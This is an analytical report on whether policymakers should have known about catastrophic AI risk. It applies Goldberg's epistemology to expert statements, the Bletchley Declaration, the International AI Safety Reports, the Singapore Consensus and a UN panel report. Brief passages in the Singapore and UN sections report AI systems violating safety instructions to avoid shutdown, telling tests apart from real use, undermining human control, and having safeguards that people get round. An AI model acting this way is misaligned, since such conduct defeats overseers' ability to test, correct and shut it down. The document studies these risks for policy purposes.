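# Whether expert statements and consensus reports determine what AI policymakers should know

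## What it means to say that an official should have known

Since 2023, scientists, company leaders and governments have issued public documents about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They include a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that researchers and executives signed in 2023, the Bletchley Declaration that governments agreed at a British summit that year, and the International AI Safety Reports, in which a large group of experts reviews the research. With varying confidence, these documents raise the catastrophic-risk claim, that advanced AI could cause mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. None of them is legally binding. But if a minister ignored them and such a harm followed, people would say that she should have known.

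Whether it is fair to say that an official should have known something depends partly on what the phrase means, which philosophers who study knowledge have examined in other settings. The most useful account here is *Should have known* (2017) by Sanford Goldberg of Northwestern University, which discusses doctors, scientists and friends. No published work seems to apply his account to officials who deal with AI, so this report's application is a reconstruction. The closest published claim may be the legal scholar Noam Kolt's (2024) that policymakers have a responsibility to consider long-term, society-wide risks from AI as well as pressing problems such as bias and privacy. He cites the harm of overlooking rare disasters, as COVID-19 showed, and the example of fields such as public health and climate science.

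### Goldberg's three conditions

On Goldberg's analysis, a person should have known a fact if she does not know it, someone else has or would have a legitimate expectation about what she knows or how she has informed herself, and she could meet that expectation only by knowing the fact. Nobody needs to have had the expectation in mind at the time. Goldberg regards this analysis as uncontroversial and spends most of the paper defending a bolder claim, that all three conditions can hold for someone whose own evidence put her in no position to know the fact.

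"Expect" can mean predict or require, and Goldberg (2018) means require in *What we owe each other, epistemologically speaking*. Goldberg's test is to suppose you learn that your doctor does not know the best treatment for a common condition. If you had merely predicted that she knew it, the rational response would be to drop the prediction. Instead, people keep the expectation and criticise the doctor for not meeting it.

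Some requirements are out of order, however. Goldberg imagines an imperious boss who requires every worker to know absolutely everything about the efficient running of the business. Workers who fall short of that deserve no rebuke, because the boss had no right to demand it. A legitimate expectation is one to which people may properly hold each other, and Goldberg admits that he has no precise theory of when this is so. He does assume that law and morality set limits, and that an unjust practice cannot produce legitimate expectations. (Writers on public administration use the same phrase differently. Alexander Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, discusses what people expect an agency itself to do in future, and what the agency owes them when it cannot do it. Goldberg's expectations concern what a person knows.)

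The doctor who has not kept up with research shows how the conditions work. In the version that Mona Simion gives in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, a doctor believes that stress causes stomach ulcers and has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. Patients have a right to expect their doctor to follow the literature. Had she followed it, she would know about the bacteria, and she does not. Everything she has read may support her belief in stress, and she should have known better all the same. (Simion takes the example from Goldberg's side of the argument; she herself objects that bad social practices can generate bad expectations.)

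Goldberg says patients get such a right from two sources. One is the role a person plays in a legitimate social practice, which creates what he calls a practice-generated entitlement. Law supplies some of the content of these entitlements, since courts hold doctors negligent and clients can sue incompetent lawyers. Professional bodies supply more, and some develops as people rely on one another for information. The other source is the general standards, both moral and epistemic (concerning knowledge and evidence), that people apply to one another whatever their jobs.

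Not everything that people regularly do in a practice is required of them. Goldberg points out in *Should have known* that most football players run fast, but that the rules of football give nobody a right to expect speed. Matthew Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, thinks the line is harder to draw than this example suggests. His Professor X has always returned her referee reports within a week, so editors reasonably expect the next one within a week too. If it comes late, she has missed her own aim but broken no norm. Benton asks why some practices create duties while others only support well-founded predictions, and he does not find a full answer in Goldberg.

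Licensing rules, malpractice law and professional bodies help determine what a patient may require of a doctor. But few ministers pass an examination in their portfolio before taking office, and no professional body tells them what to read. An argument that a minister should have known something because of their role therefore has to rest on a looser arrangement, in which citizens leave decisions about public dangers to people in office and rely on them to be informed.

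How far people can rely on officials to be informed depends on the politics of their community. Goldberg describes two communities, which he calls a bit cartoonish. In the technocratic one, expert opinion is central to policy, and people traditionally rely on public officials and believe they have a right to expect them to be informed. In the libertarian one, people vouch for their own beliefs and check a source before relying on it, so they demand far less knowledge of others. Actual democracies fall somewhere between the two, and people who disagree about what a minister must know about AI may disagree partly about which community their own democracy resembles.

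General moral standards can support the claim that an official should have known something, without relying on any tradition of office. Someone whose decisions could lead to many deaths arguably owes the people at risk some care in finding out the facts. This avoids Benton's question about practices, but "some care" is too vague to settle which reports a minister should read or how soon.

### Ignorant voters, blameless ministers and failing departments

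A patient can require her doctor to know what causes ulcers without knowing it herself. Goldberg explicitly allows that the patient may expect only that the doctor has been responsible in a certain way, where a responsible doctor would have learned the fact. The same is true of a voter who has never read a report on AI safety and could not follow one. Her ignorance does not undermine her complaint that a minister should have known something, since it is a large part of why she needs a minister. But she can require only responsible inquiry. A charge against an official will often depend on whether such inquiry would have turned up a particular fact, and the voter may be badly placed to judge that.

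Goldberg deliberately separates the claim that someone should have known something from blame, and his conditions do not mention fault, although in ordinary talk "she should have known" usually carries blame. In his clearest illustration, a federal agency asks scientists to test whether a drug is safe. Through no fault of their own, the scientists have missed a concern that another group of well-known scientists had raised about the drug. Their tests are otherwise unobjectionable and show no danger, so they announce that the drug is safe. Goldberg concludes that the agency would not be justified in accepting the announcement, although it might be blameless in doing so.

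Goldberg allows that someone can have been expected to know a fact even if she had no reasonable way of finding it out. The obvious objection is that "ought implies can", meaning that people have only those duties they can fulfil. Goldberg replies that the "should" in "should have known" often reflects what others rightly expect, and that he sees no reason to limit those expectations to what the person was able to do. If he is right, a minister whose staff hid a crucial briefing from her should still have known what was in it.

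But the public can learn little from the charge alone about how well the minister did her job. An accuser who wants to blame her needs a further premise. For doctors, the philosopher William FitzPatrick, whom Goldberg cites, supplies the premise that ignorance is culpable when it comes from a culpable failure to make the inquiries the role demands. An accuser could support a similar premise about a minister with evidence that, for example, she cancelled the briefings herself or let it be known that she did not want to hear about a subject.

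Sometimes there is no individual who should have known. In a note to *Should have known*, Goldberg describes rubbish bins that needed emptying but that no sanitation worker had seen. No worker did anything wrong, yet it is tempting to say that the Sanitation Department should have known. Goldberg leaves this as a question about group knowledge that he hopes to take up later, so he argues less for the idea that an institution should have known than for the rest of his account.

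*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes that a company is reckless when it consciously disregards known weaknesses in the way it finds things out. On this account, it is negligent when it fails to invest in the systems and checks it needs to know as much about legally important risks as others can reasonably expect given governance standards. A company can be negligent in this sense even if no employee is guilty. The proposal concerns firms, and a ministry differs legally from a firm, but the same reasoning applies easily enough. Suppose a department has one unit for AI and employment, another for procurement and a third for data protection. Every official reads what the job calls for, but nobody's job includes reading research on loss of control. The department has failed to know something that the public could rightly expect it to know, and whoever drew up the units is best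 placed to answer for the failure.

### Four things a minister for AI might owe

It is awkward to say that officials should have known about catastrophic risk, because nobody can know what is false, and the catastrophic-risk claim may turn out to be wrong. Benton raises a similar difficulty against Goldberg. When a speaker asserts something false, listeners may rightly tell her that she should have known, although there was nothing to know. Goldberg treats "should have known" as a special case of a wider notion, that a person ought to have had certain evidence and ought to have believed what it supported. The wider notion suits AI better, because whether the catastrophic-risk claim is true is unsettled. Even then, "she should have known about the risk" can mean at least four things.

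A minister for AI in office in 2026 might have any of four duties to the public regarding the claim that people could lose control of advanced AI systems with disastrous results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about how likely and how severe such an outcome would be. Some think it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The minister might have to know that serious people make the claim. She might have to engage with it, which means learning what it says, having it assessed, and answering it publicly with reasons, whether or not she accepts it. She might have to believe it, or to act on it.

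Awareness is the easiest of these to argue for. The minister can know that researchers made the claim even if the claim is false, and an adviser could brief her in five minutes. But there must be some link between the researchers' documents and her role. Jonathan Matheson's *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* retells one of Goldberg's cases, in which a couple leave notes on the refrigerator when they run out of something. Jill may require Jackie to have read the note before going shopping because they have a long-standing practice of reading these notes. A note that a neighbour had pushed under the door would create no such right. Anyone who holds that the minister should have heard of the claim must show either that the documents containing it are more like the note on the refrigerator, or that the claim was so prominent, and so clearly within her portfolio, that any careful minister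 would have come across it.

Engagement requires more than knowledge. In *Normative expectations in epistemology*, Goldberg (2021) says that people also expect one another to have completed certain inquiries and consulted experts. Another of his cases shows why such expectations can hold even when the person sees no need to inquire. A lawyer called Minh mastered the law relevant to a lawsuit a year ago. That area of law seldom changes, and a trusted colleague wrongly assures him that nothing has changed since. Minh's belief fits his evidence, yet, as Matheson agrees, he was still responsible for checking, even though the evidence suggested that there was nothing to find. A minister whose adviser has told her that loss of control over AI is science fiction is in much the same position.

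The comparison has limits, because Minh has one lawsuit and the minister has many alarming claims to consider. An argument for engagement has to show why this claim deserves her time, perhaps because of the scale of the harm or the standing of the people who raise it. It also has to defend the duty to answer in public. Goldberg's conditions concern what people know and how they find out, and they do not require anyone to publish a reply, so this duty needs a premise about what explanations officials owe citizens.

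A person can believe a claim without having engaged with it, and the reverse is also possible. Matheson distinguishes whether a belief fits the evidence a person has from whether the person gathered that evidence responsibly. In his example, a football fan carefully avoids all news of a match until a spiteful friend blurts out the score. She knows the result even though she did everything she could not to inquire. Conversely, a minister could commission a serious review, question researchers on both sides, publish her reasons and conclude that loss of control is very unlikely. She would have engaged with the claim without believing it, and the case for engagement does not imply that she failed.

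To show that the minister owes belief, one would have to show that the evidence she had, or should have had, makes doubt unreasonable, or else appeal to a rule of deference. In Goldberg's technocratic community, people without expertise owe it to each other and to the experts to be willing to give expert opinion great weight and to accept it unless they have compelling reasons not to. This rule works when the relevant experts can be identified and broadly agree. When they disagree, as the 2026 report describes, the minister has no single opinion to accept, but the rule may still require her to believe something weaker, such as that a disaster of this kind is possible and that competent people take it seriously. Even a belief about the disaster's probability is disputed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and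 Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly general AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

Whether an official should act depends on considerations that have little to do with knowledge. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law places a positive obligation on states to regulate AI even though there is neither certainty nor scientific consensus about the threat. If that reading is right, the minister's government must act whether or not she believes the claim. Opponents of California's bill SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, wanted policy to rest on scientific evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes two examples of this position, an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, and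 others, and Newsom's veto message. Lofgren and Newsom plainly knew of the claim and gave public reasons for their position, so a critic would have to argue that they assessed the claim badly or required too much evidence before acting.

The minister's choices may not reflect what she thinks of the science. She might believe the claim but lack the legal powers to do anything useful, or judge that every available measure would do more harm than good. She might also doubt the claim but pay for precautions because they are cheap. Inaction is therefore weak evidence that a government did not know about a risk, and a signature on an international text is weak evidence that anyone in the government examined it.

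## What the statements, declarations and reports say, and who stands behind them

The main documents on catastrophic risk from AI differ a good deal in the strength of their claims and in their authors' connection to a minister's own government. Individuals signed some in their own names, governments negotiated one, and researchers wrote the others, in some cases with advisers whom governments had nominated. If the public may require a minister to know what these documents contain, the exact wording matters, and so do the limits the authors set on their claims.

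### The extinction statement and later appeals

The shortest of the documents is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released in May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

This sentence is a claim about priorities. It includes no probability, date, explanation of how AI might cause extinction, or evidence that it could. A researcher could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. It is an expert statement, meaning a short text that individuals sign without a shared review of the evidence, so officials can learn from it only who was worried.

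The Center explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted a short text to open up discussion and make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures take those risks seriously. For that purpose the names matter more than the wording. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. It also includes Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, so at least one legislator had heard the claim.

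The Center verified the signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They signed because they agreed with the statement, and nobody had chosen them to represent their fields. Such a list can show that many eminent people hold a view, but not what share of AI researchers do. There is almost no record of who declined to sign, apart from a remark in the press release that leaders from Meta had not signed.

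The Center claimed more in its press release than the signatories had. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had only asked the world to give the two risks comparable attention. The Center also credited the coalition with "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, which signatures cannot do. In the same press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the AI industry and governments needed to seriously confront the risk that future AI systems could threaten human existence. This request was his own, and no government had a formal duty to answer it.

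In October 2025, the signatories of a statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Unlike the 2023 sentence, this statement proposes a particular policy, under which those who want to build such systems would first have to win scientific agreement. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, followed in September by a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly speed up the development of better ones. None of these texts has any official standing.

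### The Bletchley Declaration

Five months after the extinction statement, governments adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the British summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. It is a political declaration, so it is not legally binding. The British government's published version lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

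The crucial passage concerns "frontier" AI, mainly highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models' most significant capabilities. They attributed the risks to intentional misuse and to the difficulty of making systems do what people intend. They added that these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

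"Potential" means only that such harm is possible, and the Declaration does not define "catastrophic". A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would ordinarily be called catastrophic, but it would fall well short of mass death or lasting loss of human control. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it does not mention AI takeover or human extinction. The sentence is also part of a broad text that opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and covers fairness, privacy, bias and help for developing countries, so a government could have joined for the sake of any of these.

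The governments committed themselves more clearly to studying AI's risks than to acting on them. They called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of the risks, and their agenda included building a shared, evidence-based understanding and maintaining it as AI improved. On policy, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and accepted that national approaches might differ. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they promised no specific regulation and set no timetable or penalties.

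The Declaration contains no review of evidence. The British government wrote in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that the Declaration recognised "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". This was agreement among the governments present. Diplomats reach such agreement by finding words that nobody will refuse, and it does not show whether the relevant scientists agree.

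### The International AI Safety Reports

Ministers told the UK Parliament that one outcome of the summit was a "State of the Science" report, which Bengio would lead, collecting the latest insights into the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. Each is an evidence synthesis, a report that gathers and weighs existing research without requiring its authors to agree.

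Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has helped run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, and the Crown owns the copyright. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, wrote in his foreword to the interim edition that it was important to him that the British government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The writers had full discretion over the content. Governments nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on the interim edition's scope and later on its full draft.

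Some of the nominees were academics or worked in industry. China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Others were public servants. The interim panel included Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, while Nigeria and Türkiye sent ministry staff. At least these four governments had an employee with access to the drafts.

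But no government had to approve the AI reports. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a state that has accepted one has in some sense accepted its findings. According to a disclaimer in the interim and 2025 editions of the AI reports, the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The 2026 disclaimer is slightly softer, stating only that the text does not "necessarily" represent their views.

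Contributing to the reports therefore does not imply endorsement in the way that signing a statement does. Arvind Narayanan, the critic of catastrophe probabilities, was a senior adviser to all three editions, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group for the last two. Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, was also a senior adviser in 2025 and 2026. Their participation is some reason to trust the reports' descriptions of the debate, but it does not mean they agree about the risk.

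Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). They described research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as "not yet settled science". They wrote that large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control of the technology could all emerge as capabilities advance, "although the likelihood of these scenarios is debated among researchers". They explained that researchers disagree because they often have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work and how quickly AI will improve. This explanation is useful to officials because the first two depend partly on what governments do.

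The experts also disagreed about the speed of progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Bengio added that the first attempt had no doubt missed some perspectives and evidence, and he asked for feedback.

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had 96 contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The report addresses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques can reduce them. Loss of control has its own section among the risks from malfunctions, alongside unreliability and bias. The report recommends no specific policies. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about AI's capabilities, its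 risks and how to reduce those risks. That sentence is almost unchanged from the interim edition.

In a joint foreword, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, also acknowledged that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading and how far its impact would reach. They promised to keep working "to drive global scientific consensus". Both must therefore have understood that the report did not present a verdict the experts had already agreed on.

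The 2025 edition was also partly out of date when it appeared. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and within weeks, before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He wrote that readers should bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written, and that there was no information yet that could confirm or rule out major new risks. An official who relied on the main text alone would have missed this.

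The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account of its process. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then a combined draft went to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society organisations and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", so they could reject a reviewer's objection.

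The writers stated the limits of the 2026 edition plainly:

- It makes no specific policy recommendations, and neither it nor its panel endorses any regulatory approach.
- The panel gave "technical feedback only".
- It does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it.

The United States, whose Commerce Department supplied a panel member for the two earlier editions, is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. The other 29 countries that nominated members in 2025 are all still on it. American officials therefore have a weaker connection to the 2026 Report than to the previous one.

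The 2026 edition covered only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It distinguished risks already causing documented harm from others that were more uncertain but could be severe. It reported that several companies had released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also reported that testing had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release. The report was written for policymakers, to help them make decisions before the evidence is complete.

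The governments that introduced the report were more supportive of it than its disclaimer suggests. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, pointed to significant gaps in the evidence and wrote that the world's frameworks for managing the risks were still immature. Both ministers recommended the report to other policymakers, but neither endorsed a particular finding about loss of control.

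### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new edition of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities in July. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised that May, following one in April 2025. A steering committee of 14 oversaw it, with members from universities, Singapore's digital development authority, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association) and campaigning groups such as the Future of Life Institute. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and Korean government AI safety institutes.

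The consensus in the title concerns which technical problems researchers should work on. People can agree that loss of control deserves research while disagreeing widely about how likely it is. The contributors call the document "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". It is best classed as a research agenda, intended to complement the International AI Safety Reports.

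The contributors make some stark factual claims. They write that AI systems have surpassed experts with doctorates on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that developers are distributing these capabilities with safeguards that people can consistently get round. They report that behaviour that undermines human control has become a major practical obstacle to safety testing, and they treat it as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios. They add that companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight. The research they want includes tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and clear red lines for capabilities that undermine control.

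They wrote for research funders, standards bodies and governments, and they gave some general policy advice, though it does not call for any particular law. In the executive summary they argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

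The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members for three-year terms, choosing experts from all the UN's regional groups. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

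On 1 July 2026 the panel released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), after three months of work that included one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards, so the report draws mainly on the members' own discussions. The members report "a broad consensus", but add that no member has to endorse every point. Their claim of consensus goes further than the International AI Safety Reports, whose contributors did not claim general agreement on the findings.

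In the executive summary, the members wrote that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their first example was that advanced AI might let novices do harm in fields ranging from fraud and financial manipulation to biotechnology. Fraud isn't a catastrophe in the sense of mass death, so "catastrophic" is used as loosely here as in the Bletchley Declaration.

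They were more precise about control. They wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. An official can accept these claims about missing safeguards and observed behaviour without believing that a catastrophe is probable.

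The panel also listed matters on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI raises the risk that terrorists or other non-state groups could deliberately start a pandemic. The members wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. The report does not cover military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly confined the panel to civilian matters.

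The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* for the UN's member states, and the panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The UN published the report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. According to its web page, the report would inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next annual report would inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reported that the chairs had presented the document as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries where nobody develops advanced AI.

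António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, put it more strongly at the launch. "The science is here," he said (UN News, 2026). "We can no longer say we did not know." He also told governments not to wait. Bengio was more careful in the press release, which Xinhua quoted in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He said science cannot currently guarantee that, as AI becomes more capable, it will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. If Bengio is right, governments can no longer claim not to know that this guarantee is missing, though they could still truthfully say that nobody had told them how likely a catastrophe was, because the panel had not.

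### Shared authors

Many of the same people are behind these documents, so a minister who counted them as separate warnings would overestimate their support. Bengio signed the extinction statement, chaired all three International AI Safety Reports, sat on the Singapore steering committee and co-chairs the UN panel. Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the statement, advised on at least two of the Safety Reports and joined the Singapore committee. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had worked on the Safety Reports, and the panel cites the 2026 edition as a source.

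Some overlap is normal in a young field. Most of the UN panel's members came from outside this circle, and the governments at Bletchley arrived at their wording separately. But a claim gains less support when the same researchers repeat it in a new document than when a different group reaches the same conclusion.

| Document | Type | Author | Claim about catastrophic risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
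| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Expert statement | Individual signatories, with the Center for AI Safety as host | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | No official standing |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Frontier AI has the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm | Not legally binding |
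| Interim Safety Report, May 2024 | Evidence synthesis | 75 experts under Bengio | Loss of control and AI-enabled biological attacks could emerge; researchers debate the likelihood | Independent of the governments that supported it |
| 2025 Safety Report, January 2025 | Evidence synthesis | 96 experts under Bengio | Loss of control is among the risks; the experts disagree on minor and major questions | No policy recommendations; does not represent governments' views |
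| 2026 Safety Report, February 2026 | Evidence synthesis | More than 30 writers under Bengio, with guidance from over 100 experts | Some risks are already causing harm; others are uncertain but could be severe | No policy recommendations; panel gave technical feedback only |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Research agenda | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Behaviour that undermines human control is an early warning of loss of control | Agreement on research priorities; not a policy document |
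| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | Evidence synthesis | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | The gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes | Broad consensus of members; does not represent the UN's views |

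## The view that the documents put officials on notice

A person is on notice of a danger once someone has brought it to her attention in a way that rules out pleading ignorance later. A landlord who has had a fire inspector's letter about the wiring cannot say after the fire that she had no idea. Some courts have treated official reports as notice of this kind, and a similar thought lies behind the most direct argument that officials should know about catastrophic risk from AI. It has four premises:

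1. Protecting the public from large hazards is part of the job of government.
2. In May 2023, leading researchers and company heads told governments that AI might be such a hazard.
3. In November 2023, governments agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI had the potential for catastrophic harm.
4. Governments then asked experts for the evidence, and the experts supplied it in the International AI Safety Reports.

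If all this is right, the public may require the responsible officials to know at least what those texts say. The officials need not believe that catastrophe is likely. The texts include the experts' disagreement, so an official who thought the experts had predicted a catastrophe would be as much at fault as one who did not know the texts' contents.

Several people have argued for parts of this case, though none seems to have combined them. In February 2026, Bengio told an interviewer in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some of his concerns had been only theoretical until that year. Now that evidence was appearing, he said, "we can't be in total denial about those risks". Because methods for managing the risks were falling behind, he thought the next step was "in the hands of the policymakers". In July he said in a United Nations (2026) press release that to act effectively "global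 policymakers must understand these systems".

The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) is the official text of the speech in which Guterres said "we can no longer say we did not know". It also includes the plainest statement of notice, that the assessment "goes to every government" that morning. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, called the report "the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't know", according to the United Nations automatic transcript.

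All three have worked on these reports or sponsored them, and naturally want governments to read them. Guterres's "we" and Ressa's "the world" include voters as well as ministers. A legitimate expectation has to apply to particular people, so the argument needs its first premise, about whose job it is to deal with the danger.

### Why the office matters

On 27 March 2026, former heads of government, researchers and others published The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The Elders are former leaders who campaign on global problems. "A government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens," the signatories wrote. Five of them had been presidents or prime ministers, which gives the sentence a little more weight than it would have from researchers alone, because an entitlement that arises from a practice depends partly on how people who have held an office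 understand it. But the signatories' list of urgent matters covers military AI, surveillance and the environment. They call biological, chemical and nuclear risks potentially catastrophic and do not mention loss of control.

The premise also has a legal version. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the right to life in human rights law obliges states to assess the threat from AI as well as address it. The article concedes that the human rights system has yet to deal with AI as an existential risk, so its argument remains a proposal for extending the law.

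The public can accept the premise without having decided whether the alarm about AI is real, though sceptics will say it assumes that AI belongs on the same list as floods and pandemics. Protecting people includes sorting real alarms from false ones, and a fire service that answered only the calls it already knew to be genuine would fail to protect them.

### Being told, agreeing and asking

A warning from outside government gives the public the least evidence that officials received it. The 2023 statement was not addressed to anyone in particular. The Australian journalist Michael Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks said the Center for AI Safety had released it because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". It still reached at least one government quickly. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated it to the UN General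 Assembly that September. Bengio later spoke to officials directly, telling the Security Council in September 2025 that "scientists still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people", according to the United Nations account. He listed loss of human control among the risks.

How much attention a minister owes a warning depends on who gives it and how it reaches her. If every warning obliged her to study it, anyone could decide what she reads by sending her a letter. A Turing Award winner's warning to the Security Council deserves attention for both its source and its setting, and the foreign ministries of the council's members may be expected to know what he said. But an official who has merely received a warning can reasonably let her staff decide whether it merits more of her time.

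A government that puts its name to a claim has accepted that the claim is serious. On the day the Bletchley Declaration appeared, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that it showed "international consensus that frontier AI systems represent significant risks", including the potential for catastrophic harm. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said the greatest AI powers "agree on the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI". His government went further and credited the Declaration with "establishing shared agreement and responsibility on the risks", in a passage that Victoria McCarron of the law firm Burges Salmon quotes.

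If a minister from a participating government now dismissed the whole subject as science fiction, she would have to explain what her government had meant in 2023, and she could not say that the idea was new to it. Some governments have since changed their position, which raises a separate question.

People sometimes overstate what the governments agreed to. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineering professor and one of 25 scientists who published a paper on AI risk in *Science* in May 2024, said in a University of Oxford (2024) press release, "The world agreed during the last AI summit that we needed action." The governments had agreed to act only "as appropriate". Ó hÉigeartaigh was more careful, writing that "the test will be seeing cooperation on the concrete governance steps" still to come.

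Officials who ask for evidence are more strongly expected to know what it shows than officials who only hear a warning or agree to a statement. A doctor who throws away an unsolicited leaflet about a rare disease may be careless. But if she orders a blood test for a patient and never looks at the result, almost anyone would say she should have known what it showed. By ordering the test, she chose the question and accepted that she needed the answer to make a decision. The patient, knowing she has ordered it, also stops looking for an answer elsewhere.

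Governments similarly resolved, in the Declaration published by the UK government, to support research so as to provide "the best science available for policy making and the public good". Bengio and colleagues write that the governments at the summit initiated the Safety Report because institutions that clearly understood the risks could act in proportion to how severe and likely those risks were. The arrangement resembles Goldberg's notes on the refrigerator, since the experts wrote the reports for particular readers who had said they wanted them.

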